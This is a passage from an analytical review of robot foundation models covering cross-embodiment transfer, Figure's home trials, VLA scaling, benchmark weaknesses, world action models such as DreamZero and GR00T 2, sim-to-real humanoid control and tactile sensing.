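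This is strong evidence that skills can transfer between robot bodies, but the model had already trained on recordings of the UR5e arms doing other jobs. The operators were also on their first attempts, and with practice they would probably have outperformed the model. Google DeepMind had reported a similar effect in 2025 with Gemini Robotics 1.5, the predecessor of Gemini Robotics 2, when skills demonstrated on one robot worked on two others, one of them a humanoid.

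π0.7 needed step-by-step coaching on longer new tasks. It couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply told to, but it could follow a person's spoken steps, such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then used the coaching sessions to train a high-level policy to give these instructions in the person's place, without anyone having to drive the robot through the task. The robot did about as well with this policy as it had with the person. Much of its apparent lack of motor skill was therefore a lack of knowledge about what to do next, which general language models are well placed to supply.

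Overall, Ai and colleagues report success rates that are often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. They can't be certain which tasks are new. For example, no robot recording showed anyone loading an air fryer, but similar appliances appear in the human videos and outside datasets, and a related skill may appear almost anywhere in so much data.

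### Thirty rented houses

Figure ran a larger test in unfamiliar homes. On September 17, 2026, its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robots were working in them "without any new training". He also posted four hours of footage.

The model, Helix 2.5, was tested on tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels. It succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). As 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the living-room test, partial success earned nothing, and any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. A robot that put away each of 14 toys with 96% reliability would clear the room only 56% of the time, since 0.96¹⁴ ≈ 0.56. The score is therefore compatible with a robot that does most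 individual movements well, though it is far below what a household would accept.

Figure called the test "zero-shot", meaning that the robot had no prior examples of the homes or the objects. The jobs weren't new, since Figure had trained the robot to tidy, make beds and fold towels in other places. Figure used an AI model and human reviewers to check that the test objects didn't appear in that training data.

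Most of the gain came from *Index*, Figure's collection of recordings of people going about ordinary activities. An otherwise identical model without Index succeeded in 9% of trials (Fox gives 8%). That model started from random numbers, with no earlier training, so the comparison shows that Index is far better than nothing but leaves open whether it is better than the usual starting point, a model trained on web pictures and text. Helix 02, which did start from such a model, is a more useful benchmark. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 succeeded as often in the 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 did at a single site where Figure had collected data, and used half as much task-specific data.

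Unusually, Helix 2.5 learned from Index alone before its robot training. If other companies can repeat this, robot makers may depend less on general AI models than people who see robotics as an application of those models would expect.

Index is not robot experience, but it is very large. Figure's *Introducing Index* counts 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments in every 1,000 hours. By October, Fox reports, contributors were adding about 35 minutes of recordings every second. At that rate, Index grows by

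35 × 86,400 ÷ 60 = 50,400 hours a day

or about 2,100 years of recordings each year. Goldberg's 100,000 years would take less than half a century without any further growth, if an hour of watching people were worth as much as an hour of driving a robot. Figure found that performance rose steadily with the amount of Index data, which suggests that such hours are worth something.

In Physical Intelligence's experiments, a model learned from human video only after training on plenty of varied robot data. With little of that training, the network represented human hands and robot arms as unrelated things. The two representations began to overlap as the training increased, and performance on new tasks rose with the overlap. Figure trained in the opposite order, with human recordings first and robot data afterwards, so the two companies' results don't contradict each other. They don't show how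 much robot data a company needs to make use of a huge supply of human recordings.

极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry dispute Figure's interpretation and say the model doesn't generalise at all. That seems too strong for new homes and objects, since the model succeeded completely 237 times in places where Figure had collected no data. The criticism could be right about new jobs, since the test didn't include any.

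### Twenty thousand hours of robot data

Wu and colleagues tested how much a VLA gains from more robot recordings. They trained versions of LingBot-VLA on amounts ranging from 3,000 to about 20,000 hours of teleoperation, recorded on nine types of two-armed robot. Success on 25 test tasks rose consistently as the training data increased, and showed no sign of levelling off at 20,000 hours. The trend was similar on all three robots in this comparison.

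That range covers fewer than three doublings of the data, so it can't support a forecast far beyond 20,000 hours. The full test used 100 tasks and 22,500 trials on real robots, making it one of the largest of its kind. Each model was first trained on 130 demonstrations of each task on each type of robot. Even so, LingBot-VLA completed only 16.87% of its trials, compared with 13.00% for π0.5, 7.31% for Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 and 3.85% for WALL-OSS.

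These figures are surprisingly low next to the 90% that π0.7 often reaches. Part of the reason is that the tasks were deliberately varied and detailed. LingBot-VLA completed about 35% of the steps on average, so many trials partly succeeded. On the AgileX robot, it succeeded every time at one task and never at dozens of others. An average over 100 fixed tasks is therefore a better guide to what these models can do than results on a handful of tasks chosen by a company to test its own model.

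GR00T N1.6 was well behind π0.5 on three of the robots, but on the fourth, the Galaxea R1Pro, the two were about level, at 14.29% for GR00T and 14.10% for π0.5. Wu and colleagues attribute GR00T's stronger result there to the large amount of Galaxea data in its earlier training. Skills transferred only partly between robots, even with 130 new demonstrations per task.

Robbyant has since tripled the data. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) describes LingBot-VLA 2.0, which trained on 50,000 hours of recordings from 20 kinds of robot and 10,000 hours of video filmed by people doing tasks. During training, the model also predicts what the scene will look like next.

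### Why a high score can mislead

Many papers report far better results than these, often from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. LIBERO's test scenes closely resemble its training scenes, so a model can do well by memorising where things are and which movements to make. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Models that had scored above 90% fell to 0% in some of the altered tests. Some still reached for the usual spot after the target had been swapped, and behaved much the same when given nonsense instructions.

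*The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of 582 papers, sets four conditions a score must meet to count as evidence of progress and finds that current practice meets none of them.

The LIBERO test no longer separates the best models, because several recent ones score over 98% and are within about two points of each other, a gap that a different random seed could produce. Strong models score around 40–55% on RoboCasa, a harder simulated test with more realistic rooms, but fewer than 30% of the papers use any of the harder tests.

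The measurement must also match the claim. Nearly all the papers report success rates, and 57.9% report nothing else. On success rate alone, a robot that slams a plate into the rack scores the same as one that places it gently, and one that takes ten minutes scores the same as one that takes ten seconds. Figure's rule about safety interventions partly fixes this because it makes at least the most dangerous behaviour count.

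Results from different laboratories are hard to compare because each has its own robot, objects and definition of success. Many studies also run only 10 to 20 trials per task. If a robot succeeds in 12 of 15 trials, its measured success rate is 80%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 93%. Only 16.7% of the papers give any such range. Helix 2.5 had 420 trials, which narrow the interval to roughly 52–61%, or somewhat wider because trials in the same house are not independent. The weakness of Figure's test is that the company chose the jobs, ran the trials and published the results itself, and no other laboratory has tested its own robot in the same 30 homes.

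The last condition is that a simulated score should predict performance on a real machine. The survey finds that it can when engineers have matched the simulator to a particular robot and checked the two against each other. SimplerEnv, which imitates two specific laboratory set-ups, predicted real results well for the models it was designed to test, but its predictions failed for newer general models. Most simulated tests have had no such check. LingBot-VLA completed 86.68% of its trials in simulated scenes with random clutter and lighting, five times its success rate on physical robots. The tasks were different, so the gap doesn't measure the simulator's error, but a reader who saw only the simulated score would badly overestimate how well the model controls a physical robot.

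## Robots that predict the results of their actions

A standard VLA turns images and an instruction into a movement, but its training does not require it to predict what that movement will do. World models predict this, as video or as a list of numbers describing the scene. A *world action model* (WAM) is a policy that predicts the coming images and the robot's own movements together. Researchers connect this advance with machine understanding of the physical world more often than any other advance in robotics. It also changes which recordings a robot can learn from.

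### Predicting the picture as well as the movement

Let *o* be the current images, *c* the instruction, *a* the next chunk of actions and *o*′ the images that follow. A VLA learns p(*a* | *o*, *c*), the probability of each movement given the images and the instruction. A WAM learns p(*o*′, *a* | *o*, *c*), which splits into two factors:

p(*o*′, *a* | *o*, *c*) = p(*o*′ | *o*, *c*) · p(*a* | *o*, *o*′, *c*)

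The first factor is a video forecast. For example, if the gripper holds a plate above a rack and the instruction is to load it, the forecast predicts what the next second or two will look like. The second factor, called an *inverse dynamics model*, gives the joint movements that would turn the current view into the predicted one.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the training error also has two parts:

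−log p(*o*′, *a* | *o*, *c*) = −log p(*o*′ | *o*, *c*) − log p(*a* | *o*, *o*′, *c*)

A robot recording contains everything needed to calculate both parts of the error. A captioned video of a person loading a dishwasher contains *o*, *o*′ and *c* but no robot commands *a*, so engineers can train on only the first part. A VLA's error has only one part, −log p(*a* | *o*, *c*), which can't be calculated without *a*. To train a VLA on the same video, engineers first have to estimate the person's hand movements and treat them as actions.

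The second factor still needs robot data, but perhaps not much, because the command that moves a gripper two centimetres to the left depends on the arm and hardly at all on whether the job is laundry or cooking. The part of the model that can learn from video therefore handles most of the world's variety.

This works less well when the pictures leave out something important, such as force. A robot can hold a steel cup lightly or grip it three times as hard, and the two videos will look the same, so no inverse dynamics model can recover the right force from them.

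### DreamZero

The clearest example of a WAM is DreamZero, which Ye, Ge and colleagues built at Nvidia and describe in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026). They started from Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters, and added small networks that read the robot's joint positions and convert actions to and from numbers the generator can process. They used flow matching to train a single network on both video and commands, rather than a separate model for each, so that the movements would stay consistent with the pictures.

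DreamZero generates video and movement in chunks of 1.6 seconds, or 48 actions at 30 per second. The robot carries out these actions while the model computes the next chunk. Software then replaces the predicted images in the model's memory with what the cameras recorded. This correction after every chunk counters the drift from reality that grows with each step when an ordinary video generator continues its own output.

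The first version took 5.7 seconds to compute each chunk, over three times as long as the chunk lasted. The engineers cut this to about 0.15 seconds, partly by using faster chips and partly by reducing the number of flow-matching steps from 16 to four and then to one. To make a single step work, they trained the model to output clean actions while its video was still mostly noise. Performance hardly fell, which suggests that a robot doesn't need a finished video prediction to act. Much of the benefit may therefore come from what the network learned while training to predict video.

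The robot data came from about 500 hours of teleoperation on the AgiBot G1, a two-armed mobile robot, in 22 places such as homes, restaurants and supermarkets. Operators did long sequences of useful tasks instead of repeating one task, and each recording contained about 42 subtasks. When Ye and colleagues compared equal hours of varied and repetitive data, the varied data gave better results. They then compared their model with π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 in unfamiliar surroundings with unfamiliar objects. Both VLAs had trained on thousands of hours of other robot data before training on the same 500 hours.

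| Average task progress on the AgiBot G1 | DreamZero | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks that appear in the 500 hours | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| Ten tasks that don't | 39.5% | 16.3% |

The second group included ironing, untying shoelaces and taking a hat off a mannequin. The VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction. VLAs without the earlier robot training made almost no progress on either group.

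Task progress counts partly finished work, so it produces higher scores than a count of completed tasks. Ye and colleagues report both measures for a second robot, a single Franka arm. DreamZero averaged 49% progress on new tasks but completed only 22.5% of its trials, or nine out of 40, with two trials on each of 20 tasks. GR00T N1.6 completed five and π0.5 completed three. DreamZero led on both measures, but its lead in completed tasks comes from only a handful of trials.

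DreamZero's lead also shrank when demonstrations were plentiful. With 33 hours of demonstrations for folding shirts and 40 hours for clearing tables, it did about as well as the best VLA on those tasks. It was clearly ahead only at packing fruit, where it had 12 hours of data.

Most of DreamZero's failures came from errors in the predicted video, which the robot followed accurately. Ye and colleagues infer that better video generators will make better robots. If so, robotics will gain from work that companies mostly do for other reasons, such as making films and advertisements. People who see robotics as an application of general AI would expect this.

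Videos of new tasks also helped DreamZero, even though they didn't include commands. Adding 12 minutes of video of people doing the tasks, or 20 minutes of another robot doing them, raised the model's progress on new tasks by more than 42% relative to its starting value. To control another type of arm, the model needed 30 minutes of recordings of a person operating that arm in miscellaneous play.

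### V-JEPA 2 and planning by search

Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) follows LeCun's plan for building world models and differs from DreamZero in two ways. It predicts a list of numbers that represents the scene, instead of pixels, so it doesn't have to forecast details such as the exact ripple of a curtain. Its robot version also starts with actions and predicts their results.

Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned from its million hours of internet video by predicting the representation of parts that the engineers had hidden. *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* (2026) reports that the model could then name the movement in short clips, such as pushing something from left to right, with 77.3% accuracy. It was worse at predicting what a person in a kitchen would do next, scoring 39.7% even with five guesses.

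In the second stage, the engineers added a predictor and trained it on 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. Given the current representation *z* and a possible action *a*, it outputs the next representation ẑ(*a*). To use it, a person supplies a picture of the desired result, which the model converts into *z*(goal). Software then looks for the actions with the smallest

‖ẑ(*a*) − *z*(goal)‖

by trying many candidates, keeping the best and trying new ones close to them. The robot makes the first movement, takes a new picture and plans again. It needs no demonstrations of the task and no reward.

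With V-JEPA 2, Franka arms could pick up objects and put them down in two laboratories that were absent from the robot data. In Meta's tests, the arm moved a cup to its target in 80% of trials and a box in 65%, but it took about 16 seconds to plan each movement. A person also had to break the job into pictures of each stage, such as the cup in the gripper and then the cup beside the plate. V-JEPA 2 predicted the results of movements but relied on these pictures for what to do next, whereas DreamZero relies on a written instruction.

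| Design | What it learns | How the robot gets its action |
|---|---|---|
| VLA | p(*a* \| *o*, *c*) | directly |
| DreamZero | p(*o*′, *a* \| *o*, *c*) | together with a predicted video |
| V-JEPA 2's robot version | the next *z*, given *z* and *a* | by searching for actions that lead to the goal |

Ye and colleagues prefer to predict pixels because video generators have already learned a great deal from the web about how the physical world behaves. Models such as V-JEPA 2, they argue, have to learn how things move from scratch. This is only partly fair to V-JEPA 2, which also learned from internet video first, although the part that links actions to results did start with those 62 hours of robot video.

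A third use of world models is to let robots practise inside them. Embo (2026), a company whose team includes the developers of a learning method called Dreamer, plans to train one large model on internet video and then improve its motor skills by reinforcement learning in predicted scenarios. Practice in predicted scenarios has worked on a small scale. In 2022 a Dreamer-based robot dog learned to roll over, stand and walk in about an hour of real time, because most of its practice took place inside a world model learned from its own falls. The danger, as with a hand-built simulator, is that a policy will learn from the model's errors. If the model wrongly predicts that a plate will stay on the edge of a table, the policy will learn to leave plates there.

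### What human video adds

*Ego4WAM* (2026) tests directly whether a model can learn from people without any record of their movements. Its baseline, which had no training on human data, succeeded in 3.15% of trials on RoboDojo, a simulated test of two-armed tasks. The researchers then trained a model on 15,000 hours of first-person video, using only its error in predicting the video. The success rate tripled to 9.45%, which is still low, but the gain is good evidence that video without commands contains something a robot can use.

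The benefit can also be specific to the objects shown in training. In 2025, Nvidia reported that GR00T N1.5 handled unfamiliar objects successfully 15% of the time, and 55% of the time after extra training that included videos of people handling those same objects. Since the objects were no longer unfamiliar, the second figure is weak evidence of how well the model would handle objects that nobody has filmed.

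*NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) describes footage that Nvidia released with a record of where the person's head and hands were. This tracking doesn't supply the missing forces and touch, but software can use it to convert a wrist's path into a gripper's path instead of guessing the motion from flat images. Nvidia has kept another 900,000 hours private. Hand tracking also makes human video useful for VLAs. Nvidia (2026) trained the VLA GR00T N1.7 on more than 20,000 hours of such video and claimed to have found a scaling law for dexterity.

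According to Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), researchers attempted to do this in the open with 50,000 hours of first-person video. They labelled the video with hand movements and descriptions, trained a WAM on it alone, and only then trained the model on robot data. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated test, the model succeeded 92.08% of the time when the test scenes were as tidy as the training scenes, and 68.88% of the time when the scenes were randomly altered. It was still sensitive to changes of scene despite its training on video of messy human surroundings, perhaps because the final training in tidy scenes narrowed what it had learned. *Open-HumanWAM* recommends increasing the diversity of the video as well as its length, in line with the results for DreamZero and π0.7.

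### GR00T 2

Nvidia combined most of these ideas in GR00T 2, a WAM that it announced on November 9, 2026. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) gives its training mix.

| Source | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First-person video of people | 403,000 | 92% |
| People using hand-held grippers | 10,000 | 2% |
| Teleoperated robots | 23,500 | 5% |

Robots recorded only 2.7 of the 50 years of data that seemed to shrink Goldberg's data gap to a factor of 2,000. The robot recordings alone leave a gap of about 37,000, and GR00T 2's performance depends on how well human video can substitute for the missing robot data.

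Nvidia's main evidence that it can is an experiment on 72 tasks with real robots. As the engineers increased the amount of human video, average progress on the tasks rose from 50% to 70%. Like DreamZero's scores, these figures measure progress rather than completed tasks.

In the separate test on 50 new tasks, GR00T 2 reached 95% success after five demonstrations of each. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), Nvidia's own account, adds that one demonstration was enough for 71%, and that without any, the robot completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once. That is consistent with the 40% average success that 易 reports for the same condition, since ten tasks never worked and the other 40 worked about half the time. With one demonstration, the robot failed about half as often as with none.

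易 adds that adapting the model to a task takes about half an hour on a single RTX 5090, a graphics card sold mainly for gaming.

GR00T 2 can also learn a task from demonstrations by a different body. With demonstrations only from people, one robot lined a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wetted the paper in 65% of trials. Another robot assembled a toy truck in 60% of trials after people had demonstrated the job with hand-held grippers. The model had no recordings of either robot doing its task, but it did need some general movement data from each robot. This fits the division into two factors, because people can show what should happen, but only the robot's own data can show which commands make its arm do it.

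For longer jobs, Nvidia puts a general reasoning model above GR00T 2 to plan the steps, check the results and deal with mishaps such as a dropped part. When assembling three kinds of toy, the robot succeeded in 71 to 84 of 100 attempts with GR00T 2 alone, depending on the toy, and in 97 or 98 with the reasoning model added.

Simple retries could account for most of that gain. A robot that succeeds on 84% of attempts and can retry once after a failure will succeed 1 − 0.16² = 97% of the time. At 71% per attempt, it needs up to three attempts to reach 98%. The movements need not have improved, as long as something detects the failure and the failure can be undone. Both are possible with a toy part on the table, but a broken glass can only be detected, not undone.

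All these results come from Nvidia's own experiments, and 易 points out that GR00T 2 has not yet been proven over long periods in complicated factories.

### What a power law predicts

Robot companies increasingly claim that performance improves according to a *power law*, as it does in language models. In its simplest form, the error *E* after training with an amount of computation *C* is

*E* = *k* · *C*^(−*b*)

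where *k* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the error starts at 100.

| Computation | Error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 79 |
| 100 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 50 |

Every tenfold increase in computation removes 21% of the remaining error, so each gain is smaller than the last and takes ten times as much computation. Power laws are valuable to companies because the points form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. A company can train several small models, extend the line and estimate what a large one would achieve before paying for it. The same formula works with hours of data in place of computation.

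Generalist, an American robotics company, reported such a law for its GEN-0 model in November 2025. The company had 270,000 hours of recordings of objects being handled and was adding about 10,000 hours a week. As the training data grew, the model's error in predicting the next action on various tasks fell along a power law. A model with one billion parameters stopped learning from new data, while models with seven billion or more continued to improve. In 2026 Generalist reported that its successor, GEN-1, averaged 99% success on a set of tasks after about an hour of robot data for each. The GEN-1 result is more persuasive to a customer, because prediction error measures how closely a model's output matches a recording, and a robot can match recordings closely and still fail at the task.

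Even when error falls smoothly, some skills can remain unreliable, because tasks tolerate different amounts of error. For example, suppose a gripper's position error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres. If a bowl can land up to 20 millimetres off target, the robot would place it correctly 95% of the time. If grabbing the rim allows only 3 millimetres either way, the robot would succeed 24% of the time. Under a power law with *b* = 0.1, halving the error would take about a thousand times as much computation. Placing would then be almost perfect, but grabbing would still succeed only 45% of the time.

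Averaging over time also hides failures. Fingers may take half a second to close on a rim in a recording that lasts half a minute. A model's average error could fall smoothly as it got better at predicting the other 98% of the recording, even if its predictions for that half-second never improved. The problem is worse in video prediction, because the point of contact also fills only a few pixels of each image. A company that wants to show that scaling will produce a useful robot should therefore publish a separate curve for each skill, including those that aren't improving.

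### Prediction and cause

A WAM's forecast depends on what the people in its training videos usually did. In the warehouse example, high pushes looked safer only because the workers saved them for stable boxes. A video model trained on that footage could forecast the workers' pushes very accurately, but a robot that used it to choose its own push would choose the more dangerous one.

V-JEPA 2's robot version could learn the same kind of false pattern, even though its input includes the action. People chose the actions in its 62 hours of data, and this could mislead the model wherever they knew something the cameras missed.

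In everyday tasks the cameras record most of what matters, so video is a better guide to causes than the boxes suggest. A plate pushed past the edge of a table falls no matter who pushes it or why. DreamZero's attempts to untie shoelaces are some evidence that its predictions extend to actions missing from its robot data. They are weaker evidence that it understands laces and knots in general, because the web video used to train the model probably includes many people untying shoes.

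Psychologists study what babies expect of objects by showing them impossible events and measuring how long they stare. Researchers have adapted the method for video models. They show a model two nearly identical clips, one possible and one impossible. In the impossible clip, for example, a ball might roll behind a screen and be gone when the screen lifts. The model passes if its prediction error is higher for the impossible clip. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues reported that V-JEPA, the forerunner of V-JEPA 2, passed 98% of the time on one set of clips, where guessing would give 50%, but only 62% and 66% of the time on two other sets. Later that year Florian Bordes and colleagues released IntPhys 2, a harder version with more realistic scenes. Most models they tested scored close to chance, while people were almost always right.

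A high score on such a test shows that the model has learned a regularity, such as that balls don't vanish, but not how far that regularity extends. Bingyi Kang and colleagues examined this in 2024 by training video generators on simple animations of moving shapes whose exact laws they knew. The generators were nearly perfect on motions similar to those in training but failed on motions outside that range, and larger models didn't fix the problem. A generator trained only on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square. It had matched the colour to the closest example and had not learned that objects keep their shape. Today's generators are far better and have been trained on far more data, so they make fewer such mistakes. The extra data also makes it harder for testers to find situations that are really new to them.

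In all of these tests, the model only watches. A test of cause and effect would have the robot take two different actions from the same starting scene and compare each prediction with what happened. The actions should include bad ones, because a model trained mainly on successful demonstrations may predict a neatly loaded rack even when the gripper is about to release the plate too early. A robot that plans with that model would get no warning of the mistake.

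## How robots learn balance, touch and recovery

Recorded demonstrations contain little about how to balance a body unlike the demonstrator's, how hard to squeeze an object, or how to recover from a mistake that no demonstrator made. Engineers fill these gaps with trial and error in simulation, touch sensors, and practice on real robots.

### Following a person without falling over

A motion-capture recording of someone squatting gives the angles of the knees and hips, but not the motor forces that would let a robot squat without toppling. *Motion-tracking* controllers use the recording as a target and find the forces by reinforcement learning. Software first converts the person's poses into poses the robot can reach. A simulated robot then tries to follow them and earns reward for staying close to them.

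Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Holosoma-Tracker*, give the full recipe for a controller that Amazon built for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. Fifty times a second, the policy outputs a target angle for each joint, and a fixed rule converts it into a turning force:

torque = *k* · (target angle − current angle) − *d* · (joint speed)

The first term pulls the joint towards the target like a spring, and the second damps the movement. For each error *e* that the designers want to keep small, the reward is

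*r* = *w* · exp(−*e*²/σ²)

where *w* is a weight and σ sets the tolerance. For the wrists and upper body, *w* is 2 and σ is 10 centimetres. An error of 2 centimetres therefore earns 1.92 points, 10 centimetres earns 0.74 and 20 centimetres almost nothing. Jerky commands, joints close to their limits and unwanted contacts cost points. A trial ends early if the robot strays too far from the recording, so a fall costs it all the reward it could still have earned. *HuMiT* (2026), a system for driving humanoids remotely, uses a reward of the same form.

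Amazon ran 262,144 simulated robots at once for 93 hours, for a total of about 250 billion steps. At 50 steps a second, that is nearly 160 years of continuous movement.

### A floor of unknown friction

Engineers call the random variation of simulated conditions *domain randomisation*. Cao and colleagues varied friction between 0.3 and 1.6, multiplied the torso and wrist masses by factors between 0.8 and 1.5, and shoved the robot every four to six seconds.

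As a simplified example of how this affects a policy, suppose a walking robot has to stop. On a floor with friction coefficient μ, its feet slip if it slows down by more than μ*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If the robot brakes at *k* times *g* and stays up, it scores *k*, so harder braking is better. If it slips and falls, it scores −2.

If every simulated floor has μ = 0.8, the best policy brakes at *k* = 0.8. On a real floor with μ = 0.7, it falls. Now let μ vary evenly between 0.3 and 1.6. For any *k* in that range, a policy that can't tell the floors apart has an expected score of

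*E*(*k*) = *k* · (1.6 − *k*)/1.3 − 2 · (*k* − 0.3)/1.3

The old policy now scores −0.28 on average. The best choice is *k* = 0.3, which never slips and scores 0.3. Randomisation has made the robot safe, but it now needs 38 centimetres to stop from 1.5 metres a second, instead of 14.

The policy can do better if its input includes the robot's recent movements, because a recent foot slip suggests that the floor is slippery. If it could estimate the friction coefficient μ exactly, it could brake at the limit every time and score 0.95 on average. Amazon's controller receives the last 0.16 seconds of joint readings and commands, which is long enough to detect a slip but too short to keep information about the floor for long.

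### From a robot hand to humanoids

OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand had a longer memory. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) introduced *automatic domain randomisation*, which widens the range of simulated conditions as the policy improves. They also found signs that the policy adapted to the real hand and cube during a trial, although its weights stayed fixed. According to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the learning code was the same code used for OpenAI Five, the company's program for playing the video game Dota 2.

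Most of OpenAI's work on solving a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand went into moving from simulation to real hardware. Irpan (2019) notes that OpenAI solved the cube with a simulated hand in two months. It took another year to get a real hand to turn a wooden block, and 14 more months to get it to solve the cube. Even then, the hand succeeded 60% of the time, and 20% of the time from the hardest scrambles, according to OpenAI figures reported by Packt Hub.

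Humanoid controllers now transfer from simulation to real robots much more reliably. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trained Nvidia's controller for the G1 humanoid on 700 hours of motion capture. In simulation, on kinds of movement absent from training, a network with 1.2 million parameters succeeded 98.0% of the time and one with 42 million succeeded 99.6% of the time, cutting failures by four-fifths. The real robot completed 123 of 124 motions, and the simulated one completed all of them.

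The standard for success was lenient, however. A motion counted as a success unless the robot's body, hands or feet were more than 25 centimetres too high or too low, so a robot could pass even if it drifted across the room. The average error for the feet was 54 millimetres on the real robot, compared with 29 in simulation, while the upper body was almost equally accurate in both.

Cao and colleagues measured the drift on a real G1 in four clips lasting between 13.5 and 32 seconds. With their basic controller and with a later version of SONIC, the robot finished on average more than a metre from where it should have been. Simulation had predicted the robot's posture well, but for Amazon's controller it had predicted much less drift than the real robot showed. Randomised training had not removed the drift, so a second version of that controller also received the robot's position from motion-capture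 cameras, which cut the average position error from 59 centimetres to 6. With a laser scanner on the robot's head instead of the cameras, the error was 13 centimetres.

In another test, people operated the G1 remotely while it carried 4.5 kilograms of equipment that none of the controllers had been trained with. The robot had to kneel, pick up a can and put it in a box on a table. It succeeded in 72.6% of trials with Amazon's controller and about 11% with SONIC when both received the same input. SONIC's success rate rose to 71.3% when it received the operator's body pose directly, so most of the difference came from the interface.

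World models may let this training use much less computing time. Cao and colleagues also trained a controller with a learned world model, which the training algorithm used to calculate how to change each action to increase the reward. This took 36 hours on one graphics chip, whereas the standard version took 6,000 chip-hours. The world-model controller followed walking, handling and dancing motions at least as closely as the standard one, but it completed only 84.9% of a broader set of motions, compared with 90.3% for the standard controller.

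One controller can also work on many different bodies. *MimicAll* (2026) describes a policy that learned to control 4,096 simulated variants of 16 kinds of humanoid. It followed 30-second motions 98.3% of the time on bodies from training and 93.5% of the time on variants outside the training range. Those variants still came from the same 16 kinds, so the result is only weak evidence of how the policy would perform on a completely new design.

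### What a fingertip sensor measures

A controller can place a robot's hand accurately without measuring how firmly the hand is holding something. Tactile sensors can provide that measurement. Some are grids of small cells whose electrical resistance changes under pressure. Others have a soft gel pad with a tiny camera behind it. The camera films how deeply an object presses into the gel and how far marks on the gel move sideways. The sideways movement indicates the forces that precede a slip.

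An ordinary camera is a poor substitute for a touch sensor during contact because images don't show grip force and the robot's fingers hide the point of contact. To estimate how much information touch adds, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TacInno*, trained a model to explain changes in the touch signal using camera images and the robot's commands. Across six simulated tasks, 37% of the change remained unexplained. When a robot lifted a can, the unexplained share was highest just before contact and as the can began to slip, and it disappeared once the can's movement was visible in the images. Much of the touch signal is therefore redundant with the images and commands, but the rest arrives when the robot most needs to adjust its grip.

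Toyota Research Institute ran one of the cleanest comparisons. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) trained policies on the same demonstrations with and without touch, and with and without a wrist camera. Every policy kept its other cameras, and each figure below comes from 60 trials on a real robot arm.

| Task | Neither | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
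|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 21.7% | 50.0% | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Insert a plug | 15.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 21.7% | 46.7% | 71.7% | 65.0% |

The robot did better with touch than with the wrist camera on all three tasks, though the difference for the plug could be due to chance. Touch made no difference to placing a rigid block, where the robot succeeded 60% of the time either way. The experiment used one kind of robot, one kind of sensor and a single training run for each condition, so the gains may be larger or smaller on other machines.

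In a second experiment, reported in *τ*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed the touch module from a vision-language-action model (VLA), and its success rate on whole tasks fell from 71.25% to 28.75%. The model still grasped the object every time, so cameras were enough for reaching and grasping but not for the precise contact that came afterwards. This fits Brooks's argument that touch is central to dexterity.

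### Having touch and using it

A policy can receive touch signals and hardly use them. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the signals with a fixed "no contact" reading while the robot worked. Three earlier policies kept most of their success at lifting a can and a bottle, and one got better with the bottle. These policies had learned mainly by copying demonstrations. That kind of training doesn't force a network to use touch when its cameras and its own commands already provide most of the same information.

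Li and colleagues therefore gave their policy an extra training task: predicting the part of the coming touch signal that images and commands can't explain. When they blocked its touch input, its success at lifting the can fell from 88% to zero. On four real tasks, the full method succeeded in 70.5% of trials. Without the extra task, adding touch input didn't improve the policy's success rate, which was 47.5% with touch and 51.5% without it.

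Simply adding touch helps some other designs more. In *ForeTac-VLA* (2026), adding touch data raised the success rate from 58.75% to 68.75%, and a better way of combining it with vision raised the rate to 80%. Each version had only 80 trials, so the first gain was eight extra successes.

There is also good evidence that touch can improve a robot's training even if the robot later works without it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, trained a policy that used only cameras to imitate one that also had touch. On four real tasks, the imitating policy succeeded 72.5% of the time and the policy with touch 76.25%, a difference of three trials out of 80. An ordinary camera-only policy succeeded 50% of the time.

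This result weakens the case for putting touch sensors on every robot, but not the case for recording touch, since the imitator needed a teacher with touch sensing. The imitator's success probably depends on familiar tasks, where it can learn a grip that usually works. It cannot detect that an object is slipping if it can't see the slip. In the ball-sorting task, the teacher never failed and the imitator failed one time in five.

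### How π\*0.6 learns from its own attempts

Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6 model practises on real robots using a method called Recap (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, *π\*0.6*, 2025). The model starts from demonstrations and then attempts the task, while people label each attempt a success or a failure. Sometimes an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake, which also shows the model how to recover.

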